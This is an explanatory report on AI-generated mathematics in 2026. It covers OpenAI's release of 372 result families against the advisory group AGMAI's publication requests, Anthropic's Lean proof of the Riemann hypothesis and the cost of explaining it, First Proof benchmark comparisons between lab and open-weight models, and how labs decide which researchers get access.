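The advisory group AGMAI had told the labs in September what to publish along with a proof. Among other things, it asks that formalisations follow community standards, and it suggests machine-readable notes that link each part of the prose to the matching code. With such notes, Hansen's team could have gone straight to the right lines of the Navier–Stokes code instead of searching for the closest theorem.

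Most of the other requests concern how the lab got its results. The October 6 release was the first chance to see whether OpenAI would follow them, and the company said it had drawn on the group's advice. It sorted its 722 papers into 372 families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), another reprint from The Economist, lists some of what was missing.

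| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI provided | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name | Only the description "internal frontier model" | OpenAI |
| The prompts | Nothing in its list of published details | OpenAI |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for 10 of the 372 families | The Free Press Journal |
| The time taken and the estimated cost | Estimates of computing, expressed as ChatGPT Pro use | OpenAI |
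| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems attempted, without saying which ones it failed | Hindustan Times |
| How the lab chose the problems | A reason for the exercise: the model had outgrown the company's existing tests | The Free Press Journal |
| A repository that no lab controls, with a record of changes | A GitHub repository of its own, which keeps earlier versions public | The Free Press Journal |
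| Lean code where possible, and a clear note where it is missing | Code for 127 of the solved problems at first, and a warning that results without code could contain mistakes | Hindustan Times, The Free Press Journal |
| Readable papers that cite earlier work | A promise to do better in future releases | OpenAI |

OpenAI came closest on formalisation and kept adding code after the release. By the time Lee wrote about it that same week, the company said it had formalised about 300 of the main results.

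The prompts matter more than the missing model name, since nobody outside OpenAI could have run the model anyway. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). How impressive that is depends on the prompt. One that only states the problem leaves all the work to the model, while a ten-page prompt that suggests a strategy may contain the main idea. Mathematicians need to see the prompt to tell whether the model found that idea or whether it came from a person or an earlier paper.

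OpenAI could have published the prompts with almost no effort. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure, so there was probably little text to prepare. The company may have had a commercial reason to keep its methods private, but it was asking mathematicians to accept a claim about those methods.

Individual results also varied around the average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal lists exceptions to the standard procedure, including a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. These are among the results whose cost people would most like to know. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* notes that Navier–Stokes was different again, because it took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions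 of dollars of computing.

AGMAI's public reaction was mild. The group called the release the start of a process, not the end, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) was much more critical, accusing OpenAI of borrowing AGMAI's legitimacy while ignoring AGMAI's objection to such tests on internal models.

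### Nearly ten failures for every success

If the model tried 4,000 problems and solved or advanced 372 of them, its success rate was about 9.3%. The rate for complete solutions must be lower, because some of the 372 families contain only partial progress. These rates are rough, since OpenAI's total is approximate and a family is not quite the same as a problem.

Solving 9% of open research problems is impressive, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the total needed to calculate that rate. But the rate means little unless we know how hard the problems were. If 400 of the 4,000 were much easier than the rest, the model might have solved 93% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones, or about 9% of each. A mathematician working on a hard problem would have much more to fear in the second case, but the published total doesn't show which case is true. AGMAI asked for the number of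 failures on problems "of comparable difficulty" for this sort of reason.

The failures also affect how far to trust the successes, especially those without Lean code. A model that attempts thousands of problems has thousands of chances to write something convincing but wrong. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that one failed attempt in a hundred produced a convincing but wrong proof, and that nobody at OpenAI noticed. About 36 of the 372 published results would then be false. Lean would have caught most such errors in the 127 results with code, so nearly all the false results would be among the other 245, or about one in seven of them. The real rate may be far lower, but OpenAI is in a much better position than anyone else to estimate it because it has the failed attempts.

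The list of failed problems would show a doctoral student which questions a very strong model could not solve, and so where several years of work might still be worthwhile. It might also show specialists what kinds of problem are difficult for AI. AGMAI asked only for the number of failed problems, so OpenAI did not refuse a request by keeping the list private. But OpenAI has information that nobody else has about more than 3,600 open problems, and it could publish a list of titles without anyone having to write a readable paper.

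The gaps in this release are better evidence than the withheld Yang–Mills proof for The Economist's charge that labs keep back details, because they affected hundreds of results at once and no outside committee had any part in them. They give less support to the charge that secrecy creates an illusion of progress. Lean has verified a large share of the results, so much of the progress is real, but outsiders can't judge how evenly it is spread.

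### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

The Economist's article doesn't say which promises the labs have broken. OpenAI made several on October 6 and has kept some of them. It said it would add more Lean code, and did so within days. It also said it would fund workshops and conferences on the major results, and Kopalnia Wiedzy describes the $5 million it gave to the Simons Foundation as money for such events.

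OpenAI also promised to look for a repository run by the mathematical community and to improve the exposition and citations in future releases. In its next release, twenty days later, it published two proofs as raw output and left outside experts to explain them. AGMAI had asked the labs to have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements, instead of leaving that work to mathematicians. It thought a substantial improvement would be easy.

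OpenAI says in its defence that its manuscripts are raw research data and that its release process is still changing in response to feedback. Both points have some merit. Calling the manuscripts data is more honest than presenting them as finished papers, and AGMAI itself encourages labs to publish a model's first drafts, though in addition to the cleaned-up version. The process has also changed since September, when the company published a paper with code. In early October it added statistics and a system for corrections, and by the end of that month it was asking outside experts how to release each result.

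But the comparison with data supports AGMAI's requests more than it excuses OpenAI. An astronomer who publishes raw observations also reports which telescope made them, its settings and which nights she excluded, because other astronomers can't interpret the data without this information. For an AI model's mathematics, the equivalents are the prompts, the failed attempts and how the lab chose the problems, and OpenAI left out most of this on October 6. Astronomers also usually analyse their observations before announcing a discovery, whereas OpenAI's announcement described its October 26 manuscripts as both raw data and three new discoveries.

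## Paying for a chatbot to understand a published proof

Martin Bridson's longer-term fear was that mathematicians would have to pay for a chatbot to understand a piece of research. This could happen even if the labs published every proof, but only if new proofs were too long or obscure for people to read unaided, only AI could explain them, a few companies sold the only AI good enough to do it, and nobody offered a free substitute. Three weeks after Bridson spoke, Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could read, which is the best test of his argument so far.

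People who paid for a chatbot's explanation of a published proof would be buying understanding. To understand something, Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, is to "make it fit in your brain", and someone who has done that can work the result out again from its main idea. Until recently, nobody could have sold this understanding separately from the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that convincing people of a theorem and explaining it to them used to be the same act, because the only way to check a proof was to follow its reasoning. Now a check in Lean can convince people that a theorem is true even if nobody can explain it.

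### Which proofs people can read

On November 20 Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He said a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure, but three days later he admitted it was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, still far too long to read.

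Alpöge could not explain the whole proof either. He chose the approach, but an internal version of Claude supplied key steps in areas he did not know well. He warned that his summary of those steps "might make zero sense". Bridson called the announcement historic and said he expected the proof to take time to understand, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

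The number of lines exaggerates the difficulty, though. Anthropic has also used Claude to write a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof specialists have understood since the 1990s. Much of the Riemann code could also be cut. "I bet most is unnecessary in the end," Alpöge wrote, and on November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, again written with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, a cut of 99.6% according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Both are still code, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) cautions that code is different from an argument written for mathematicians to study.

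OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is 166 pages long, shorter than some proofs people have written. Javier Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones or show how one idea leads to another, NPR reported. An editor who understood the argument could fix that. Bryna Kra thinks such problems arise because the labs train models to find answers, not to help people understand them, according to the Greek news site ot.gr.

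The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was much easier to read. The conjecture is about maps that send each point to another whose coordinates are polynomials in the original coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or squashes space near each point. If it is a nonzero constant, the map never squashes a small region flat, so one can reverse it near each point. The conjecture was that one could then reverse the whole map.

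Alpöge's map has a determinant of −2 at every point, but it sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. A student can check this by just differentiating some polynomials and putting in three sets of numbers. Other people had verified the result by the next morning.

Mathematicians could check the counterexample without fully understanding it. Within two days of the announcement, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that one could see it was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". By November, Geordie Williamson was using the result as his example of AI mathematics that people had quickly understood and learned from, so an explanation seems to have followed without much trouble.

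A chatbot subscription would not solve the problem in Williamson's other example, the unexplained advance on Hadamard matrices. A chatbot can help explain a published proof, but it can only guess how another model found the result. Readers who want to know that need Anthropic to publish more.

Labs can also make their own results readable. In August an unreleased version of Claude raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied the argument and wrote a concise note for experts. Alpöge published in November before anyone had done the same for the proof of the full hypothesis, so that proof was obscure partly because he chose not to wait.

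### Who explained the Riemann proof

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on November 21. They said they looked forward to other mathematicians explaining its new ideas, in a statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026). People had already started. Siniša Slijepčević of the University of Zagreb told the Croatian site srednja.hr, in *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, that at least ten accounts of the basic ideas appeared within 24 hours. He estimated that they covered only 15 to 20% of the proof.

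It was so easy to cover that much because of how the argument is structured. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a free illustrated guide with links to the code, divides the argument into three steps. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single vertical line.

1. The proof bounds how far certain weighted counts of primes can rise above their expected values. Over long stretches, arbitrarily far along the number line, the excess at x is at most about √x.
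2. A zero to the right of the line would push the excess above this bound somewhere in those stretches, so there is no such zero.
3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either.

Number theorists already understood the methods of the second and third steps. The difficult part is the bound, which requires a chain of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. If x is a million, the chain has about a thousand lifts. Slijepčević described this construction as a very deep logical hole that his team had to dig out layer by layer, and thought the most valuable ideas were probably at the bottom.

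His team produced a prose account of the whole proof in four days. Several dozen AI agents worked from a shared database, while mathematicians wrote hundreds of prompts to keep the agents from getting lost in the code. The team also recognised that some key steps relied on theorems by the Croatian mathematicians Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whose names did not appear in the code.

Others produced long accounts too. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote one that had reached 265 pages by November 22, though some intermediate results still lacked readable proofs. The rh-lean-roadmap project published 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki published 1,155. AI did much of the work on both, and according to Root.cz, nobody has fully reviewed either.

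On December 2 Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026). The note is useful because it shows how the hypothesis follows once one of the necessary arithmetic bounds is in place. Holtz states that she does not derive that bound, so readers still have to look elsewhere for the hardest part. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) is therefore too generous in presenting the note as the moment when the discovery became accessible to people.

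For the first two weeks, AI was nearly the only thing that could explain the proof, since the long accounts of it depended on AI. Slijepčević thinks a professional could now read and check the entire argument, given several years. Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a rival proof of about 900 pages without AI, which mathematicians are still working through. If it is correct, people could understand why the hypothesis is true without opening Anthropic's code.

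Bridson's assumption that only a few companies sell good enough AI looks sound for now. Rubinstein used Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The Zagreb team used its own platform, Aleph, but srednja.hr does not name the models Aleph runs on. It is also unclear which models other groups used to turn the Yang–Mills code into readable mathematics within hours. But Rubinstein's choice of tools also shows that no single company controls the explanation, since Anthropic found the proof and its two main competitors sold him help in understanding it.

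The assumption that there is no free substitute for a paid chatbot is the most clearly wrong. Rubinstein and the Zagreb team needed AI to write their accounts, which anyone can read without it. One group can pay for an explanation and then share it with everyone.

### What it costs to have a model read 17 million lines

The proof's length gives a rough estimate of what that group would have to pay, because AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text a few characters long. The Riemann archive contains about 175,000 files and 239 million bytes, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The byte count is probably the compressed size, because it works out to only 14 bytes a line, which is very short for Lean. If an average line has 45 characters and a token covers three characters, each line takes 15 tokens and the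 whole proof takes about 255 million.

NPR estimated that the 130 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote while solving Navier–Stokes would have cost $6 million to $10 million at the September 2026 rates for the company's most advanced public model, or $46 to $77 per million tokens. Companies charge less for text that a model reads than for text that it writes. At a typical ratio of one fifth, reading would cost about $9 to $15 per million tokens.

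| Version of the Riemann proof | Lines of Lean | Tokens, at 15 a line | Cost of one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 255 million | $2,350 to $3,900 |
| Readable | 300,000 | 4.5 million | $42 to $69 |
| Compact | 76,000 | 1.1 million | $11 to $18 |

The number of tokens per line is the weakest assumption. If the full size is 239 million bytes, reading the original would cost about a third as much. For comparison, reading the Navier–Stokes paper once would cost about $2, at 1,000 tokens a page.

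These figures leave out most of the work of explaining a proof. A model would almost certainly have to read the original in pieces, take notes and go back to earlier pieces. It would also have to reason about what it read, and companies charge for that reasoning at the higher rate. If the model wrote one token for every token it read, a single pass through the original would cost about $14,000 to $24,000, and ten passes would cost about $140,000 to $240,000.

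The estimate also excludes the cost of checking. Someone has to compare the model's explanation with the code, as Anders Hansen's team did with parts of Navier–Stokes. If a full check of the Riemann proof takes a professional several years, it will cost far more than a few readings by a model. A mathematician who trusts the chatbot without checking saves that money, but the explanation may be clear and still misstate what the proof does.

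A well-funded research group could pay these sums, but most doctoral students could not afford even one pass through the original. Five days after the release, the compact version cut the cost of a reading to less than the price of a textbook, and prices are still falling.

### How this differs from a journal subscription

Anyone can download the Riemann proof for free. The paywall Bridson describes would be on the explanation. Mathematicians have long faced paywalls on proofs themselves, because many journals charge universities to read articles that mathematicians wrote and refereed, usually without pay.

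A journal's paywall is stronger in one way, because the publisher often controls the rights to the article and can stop competitors from selling the same text. A lab that publishes a proof can't stop others from explaining it. If Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and charged too much to explain it, mathematicians could ask Gemini or read Rubinstein.

Readers can avoid paying for a journal more easily than for a chatbot, because they lose little by not subscribing if the author has posted the paper on a free server. A free explanation replaces a chatbot only for the questions its author thought to answer. Someone stuck on page 400 of a 1,155-page account may still want to ask why a step is true, and ask again if the first answer doesn't help. Mathematicians used to take such questions to a colleague, which was free if they knew one who could answer.

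A lab that sells both the proofs and the chatbot that explains them could earn more if its proofs were obscure, whereas a publisher gains nothing when an article is hard to follow. Nothing suggests that either company has made its proofs obscure on purpose, and Anthropic gave away shorter, more readable code within five days. But Holtz's note builds on that code, so some of the free explanation has depended on Anthropic's willingness to help.

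The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand. By that standard, a company that published unreadable code and sold the only explanation would be charging for the proof itself, and the two paywalls would not be sharply distinct. That is a good reason to ask labs for an explanation along with the code. But "empty" is too strong for the Riemann code, since outsiders extracted a good deal of mathematics from it in under a week.

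Riemann is also more likely than most results to get free explanations, because almost every number theorist wants one. Few of the 372 families of results that OpenAI released on October 6 will attract dozens of agents and volunteers from several countries. A specialist who needs one of the minor results will probably pay a chatbot a few dollars to explain it and not share the answer, so the next specialist will pay for much the same explanation. Bridson's paywall is most likely to appear for these minor results, though the charge would be small at current prices.

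Whether people publish such explanations will depend partly on what they get for it. Terence Tao argued in a lecture at the International Congress that mathematicians should give less weight to proving something first and more to what he calls "proof digestion", which includes exposition and refereeing. According to McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), Tao particularly values finding the right proof of a theorem after somebody has found the first one. If universities hired and promoted people for this work, a specialist with a good explanation in her chat history would have a reason to check it and post it for everyone else.

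## How far the labs' own models are ahead of everyone else's

Martin Bridson's more immediate fear was that companies would decide who gets the best models. The harm this could do depends on how far ahead those models are of the ones everyone else can use.

AI models fall into three tiers, according to who can use them. A lab's internal models are available to its staff and sometimes to invited outsiders. Anyone who pays can use a commercial model, but it runs on the company's computers, and the company can change it, raise the price or withdraw it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it permanently, though running it may take a very large computer.

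Outsiders can compare the models that labs sell with open-weight models. But they need a lab's cooperation to compare either with its internal models, so there is much less evidence of how far ahead those internal models are.

### Three rounds of First Proof

The most direct comparison comes from First Proof, the test Martin Hairer helped set up, whose first round was in February 2026. For that round, its eleven organisers chose ten lemmas, which are intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem, from their own unreleased papers. They posted their proofs online in encrypted form (*First Proof*, 2026), then gave everyone a week to try the problems.

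The best public models proved two of the ten problems in the team's own tests, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Outside groups then built harnesses, software that breaks a problem into steps and has models check each other's work, but these solved only one more. OpenAI's entry seemed to have five correct proofs and Google DeepMind's six, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Together, the two companies at least partly solved eight of the ten.

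Comparing eight with three exaggerates the lead, because neither company solved eight alone. OpenAI's entry also had some human help. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, asked the model to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and picked the best of several attempts at some problems. (Google said that nobody had intervened in its entry.) But OpenAI's model was still in training, and it solved only two problems when OpenAI researcher James Lee first tried it. OpenAI estimates that it solved at least three more as training went on, so better training probably accounts for much of the lead.

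First Proof then tightened its rules. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in June that accepted only models the public could use. The organisers ran every system themselves, and expert referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A third round in October also accepted only public models. The table shows how many of the ten problems each kind of system solved.

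| Kind of system | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal models of OpenAI and Google, combined | 8, some only partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Public models with a harness | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Public models alone | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Open-weight model with a harness | Not tested | Not tested | 0 |

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the June and October scores, since both the problems and the scoring changed. In October a wrong answer could lose marks, to discourage systems from wasting referees' time. Ten problems is also a small sample. But the problems probably didn't get easier, because First Proof allowed human proofs of up to five pages in February, eight in June and twelve in October. For June it also chose problems that several public models had failed to solve in half an hour. So by October a customer could probably buy a model at least as good as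 the one OpenAI had kept to itself in February.

All three rounds tested only the last stage of research, when somebody has already worked out what to prove. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who finds that discovering the right lemmas is often much harder than proving them. A lab that is far ahead in proving theorems may therefore not be as far ahead in the rest of mathematics.

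### Whether open-weight models can compete

Hairer said at the Royal Society that open-weight models cannot match the labs' own. Two weeks earlier, First Proof (2026) had published the best evidence for his view in a press release on the October round. That round was the first to include an open-weight model, Kimi K3, released that summer by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi's submissions cost about $2,000 in total, and all of them contained major errors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36.

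Kimi K3 may be able to prove some results despite its score of zero. A model with a one-in-four chance of solving each problem would fail all ten about 6% of the time, and a different harness might have helped Kimi K3. But the referees also read its answers and judged it generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. By that judgement, the open-weight model was at least ten months behind.

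Kimi K3 did much better on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with answers that a computer can check, than it did when referees wanted a full proof. This may be because a model can get an answer right without being able to prove it. Kimi scored about 39% on Tier 4 in July, and some models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

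The lag is shorter over a broad range of tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at four months on average in the first part of 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month lag nearly eight months. The lag also varies by subject, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity. Research mathematics seems to be one of the subjects in which open-weight models are furthest behind.

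A week after Hairer spoke, Moonshot released the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that the model beat GPT-6 Astra on one test of computer work, by 65.7% to 58.2%, but lost by 39.4% to 65.8% on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions. None of the listed tests requires research-level proofs. First Proof plans to test open-weight models separately in January 2027, because the gap has become so large, and to study how they fail. Until then, there is little reason to think Hairer's claim is out of date.

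Few mathematicians could run these models on their own machines. K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed. The earlier K3 needs at least eight top-end Nvidia processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A department without such hardware would have to rent it or pay a company that hosts the model. But it could choose between hosts, and no lab could later take the model away. If the lag in mathematics stayed at about a year, mathematicians would get permanent access to each level of ability about a year after the labs first sold it.

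### How many companies control the tools

Hairer spoke of two American companies, but Google DeepMind did slightly better than OpenAI in February. Radar Digital reported that on December 2 DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts statistics of class groups, which are objects in number theory. A team of AI agents found the proof using an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. At least three American companies can therefore produce new research mathematics with models that others can't use.

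The best system in the October round was ProofCouncil, built by a team of academics that includes Tim Gehrunger and Johannes Schmitt. It solved nine problems, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. But according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), ProofCouncil calls models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders can therefore improve on the models they pay to use, but they still depend on the companies that sell them. A mathematician who loses access to one company's model can switch to another's, but competition hasn't stopped any of the three from keeping its best models private for a time.

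Other countries also produce strong models. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. However, both companies were promoting their models for finance, and a model that is good at finance may still be poor at mathematics.

### How soon internal models go on sale

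On August 1 OpenAI announced that an unreleased version of its Astra model had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its new ‘Astra’ AI model made breakthroughs* reports. By October 2 GPT-6 Astra was on sale and First Proof was testing it. Customers waited at most about two months after the announcement, though their version may have differed from the one used on the ten problems. OpenAI's staff had been using Astra for some time before August.

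One of the ten problems was whether there are any non-sofic groups, meaning groups that finite structures cannot approximate in a certain sense. Astra showed that there are. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's observation that two models already on sale, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, had since proved the same thing in their ordinary chat windows. Some of the labs' lead may therefore come from trying problems that nobody else had thought to give a model. But whoever gave Sol and Fable the problem had the advantage of knowing that AI could solve it and what the answer was.

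Costs are falling too. OpenAI's entry in June cost $117, while GPT-6 Astra cost $36 in October and solved two more problems. The cost per correct solution fell from about $23 to about $5, although the problems were different. ProofCouncil's cost fell from $3,200 to $1,888, but that is still over $1,800 more than GPT-6 Astra cost on its own, for two extra problems. First Proof raises the concern that computing could become a barrier to basic research.

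It is much harder to say how far ahead the internal model behind the October 6 papers was. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of its 372 families of results. That is about 234 of roughly 4,000 problems, or 6%. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a pre-release GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 open problems, or 3%, with a budget of up to $300 per problem.

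The internal model's rate is twice GPT-6 Astra's, but this proves very little. With only 68 problems, GPT-6 Astra's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%, and nobody knows which set of problems was harder. The importance of the problems the internal model solved is better evidence that it was unusually strong. Leech and colleagues count 90 of its results among the 500 most important open problems on a list ranked by AI models. OpenAI could settle the question by running GPT-6 Astra on the same 4,000 problems and publishing both scores.

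### Why a few months matter

A two-month wait for a better model matters, even though a mathematician may spend years on a problem, because a lab can do a lot in that time. OpenAI began training the model behind the October papers on August 28 and published them 39 days later. The lab can choose which problems to try before its customers have access, and by the time a model like that goes on sale, the lab may already have solved many of the well-known problems the model can solve.

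Terence Tao has also described how quickly labs can respond to other people's work. A young mathematician, Stadlmann, published a proof about the size of the gaps between prime numbers, a long-standing problem. Within days, Mint reports, several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. A numerically stronger result puts a better number in the same kind of theorem, for example by showing that some gap is at most 150 rather than 200. Tao was relieved that Stadlmann had published before the problem was "contaminated", but he feared for the future of mathematics.

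She kept her priority because she published first. If the companies had announced their results a week earlier, she would have received much less credit for the same proof, and she couldn't have known she was competing with them. The companies may have used models that were already on sale, in which case equal access would not have protected her. But it would have let her improve the number herself before publishing, as a careful author probably would with a model that could do it in days.

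Fear of losing such races can make people secretive. *Getting Access*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, describes a physics workshop that restricted some panels to academics. Many participants were reportedly afraid that people connected to the labs would take their ideas and exploit them with better models. The blogger heard this secondhand, so it is weak evidence of how common the fear is. But the fear is reasonable, and it does damage even if no lab ever takes an idea, because mathematicians and physicists rely on hearing about each other's unfinished work.

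In *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, Hammersley worries that if the labs always make discoveries first, others will have little reason to try. He also suggests, more hopefully, that a flood of discoveries could revive stagnant fields and create a great deal of follow-up work. Which outcome is right depends partly on how long outsiders have to wait for the tools they need for that work.

### AGMAI's request that labs stop

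The advisory group AGMAI opened its September recommendations by asking labs "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". The surrounding sentences make clear that the group meant models that other scientists can't use, rather than proprietary models that are on sale, such as GPT-6 Astra. In the rest of the document, the group assumes that the labs will continue anyway and advises them on how to publish.

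AGMAI warned that the practice could create a two-tier system in which labs get ahead of everyone else and alienate mathematicians from their own subject, according to The Indian Express's paraphrase. The short wait for public access is a good argument for the group's request. If the public gets a model about two months after the lab announces what it can do, a halt would delay the model's theorems by only a few months, and most of these problems have been open for decades. In return, mathematicians could choose which problems to try, repeat the lab's attempts and finish work they had nearly completed.

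The labs do need to test what a model can do before they sell it, though, especially if the fellows of the Royal Society who wrote to its president in September were right to treat mathematical ability as a warning about more dangerous skills. They could do much of this testing with First Proof's method, which uses problems that people have solved but not published, so no one's open problem is taken. Someone would have to keep supplying such problems, and harder ones as the models improved. A strict halt would also have ruled out the prerelease *FrontierMath Erdős* test of GPT-6 Astra, one of the few controlled measurements of an unreleased model.

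Enforcement is a bigger difficulty, because nobody outside a lab can see which problems its staff give to an internal model. A lab could keep testing in private, save up the proofs, and publish them on the day the model goes on sale. It would appear to have complied, but mathematicians would be worse off than they are now, because they would spend the months before the release working on problems the lab had already solved.

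A halt would remove the labs' head start, but the race would still be unfair once a model was on sale, because the labs have more computing power. The estimate by Leech and colleagues implies that trying 4,000 problems would cost $400,000 to $4 million, if failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones. OpenAI can easily afford that, but most mathematics departments can't. The halt would still help someone like Stadlmann, who needs to try only one problem.

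OpenAI accepted some of AGMAI's advice about how to release results but kept producing them. According to TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*, the company defended the October 6 release by saying that it wanted to "push the frontier of human knowledge". The Kakeya proof is better evidence than this release that OpenAI defied the group, because OpenAI dates the proof to October 18, almost three weeks after AGMAI's request. The October 6 release is poor evidence because the company had solved more than 100 of the problems before the request. Infobae reports that OpenAI credited all three of its late-October results to the same unreleased system.

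When Hairer joined AGMAI, he already expected the labs to try to bend the group's words to suit their publicity. He said it would be very naive to think they wouldn't, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*. AGMAI had addressed its request to every lab, and Anthropic and Google also later announced results from internal models, in November and December respectively.

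## Who chooses which mathematicians get access

At the Royal Society, Martin Bridson asked why companies should decide who gets the most powerful models, and by what criteria. OpenAI gives some academics free accounts under published rules, so its way of choosing is the easiest to examine.

### OpenAI's free accounts

On July 29 OpenAI promised free accounts to 100,000 researchers through 2027. Each would get a year's use roughly equal to ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* that it wanted researchers to choose the problems and that its strategy was not to "try to solve them all ourselves". Thirty days later it began training the model that it would use to attempt about 4,000 open problems.

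According to *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the help page for OpenAI's programme, applicants must be research faculty or postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, physics, computer science, engineering or one of several natural sciences. They also need a relevant publication from the past three years and an eligible institution in a "supported country". Doctoral students can't apply, so they depend on a supervisor to invite them. People who meet every condition may still be turned down.

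OpenAI asks applicants how they plan to use ChatGPT, but its firm requirements are about their jobs and publications. Yitang Zhang would not have met them in 2012, when he was a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire and had published nothing for over a decade. A year later, he proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. Someone like Zhang could still buy an account, but the rules exclude the people least likely to have a grant to pay for one.

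OpenAI has also bent its rules. In July it said that eligible institutions must be degree-granting colleges or universities with a high level of research activity. One of the first two institutions it named was the Institute for Advanced Study, which grants no degrees and later became the host of the advisory group AGMAI. The exception is sensible for a programme meant for researchers. But it shows that OpenAI can admit an institution that doesn't meet the written criteria, and a university that OpenAI leaves out can't tell from the rules how to get an exception too.

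By August 10, OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 seats, for a first group of 10,000 seats. It put new applicants on a waitlist and held a lottery among eligible applicants. If every winning team filled all five of its seats, only 2,000 teams could win, or about one in six or seven of those that applied.

On November 16, OpenAI raised its target to 200,000 researchers. Its *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offers 50,000 new grants, but each is worth much less than the earlier ones. The table assumes that ChatGPT Plus still costs $20 a month, its long-standing US price.

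| | First group, from July | New round, from November |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,000 seats | 50,000 grants, or up to 150,000 seats |
| How OpenAI chooses among eligible applicants | Lottery | First come, first served |
| Seats in each grant | Up to five | Up to three |
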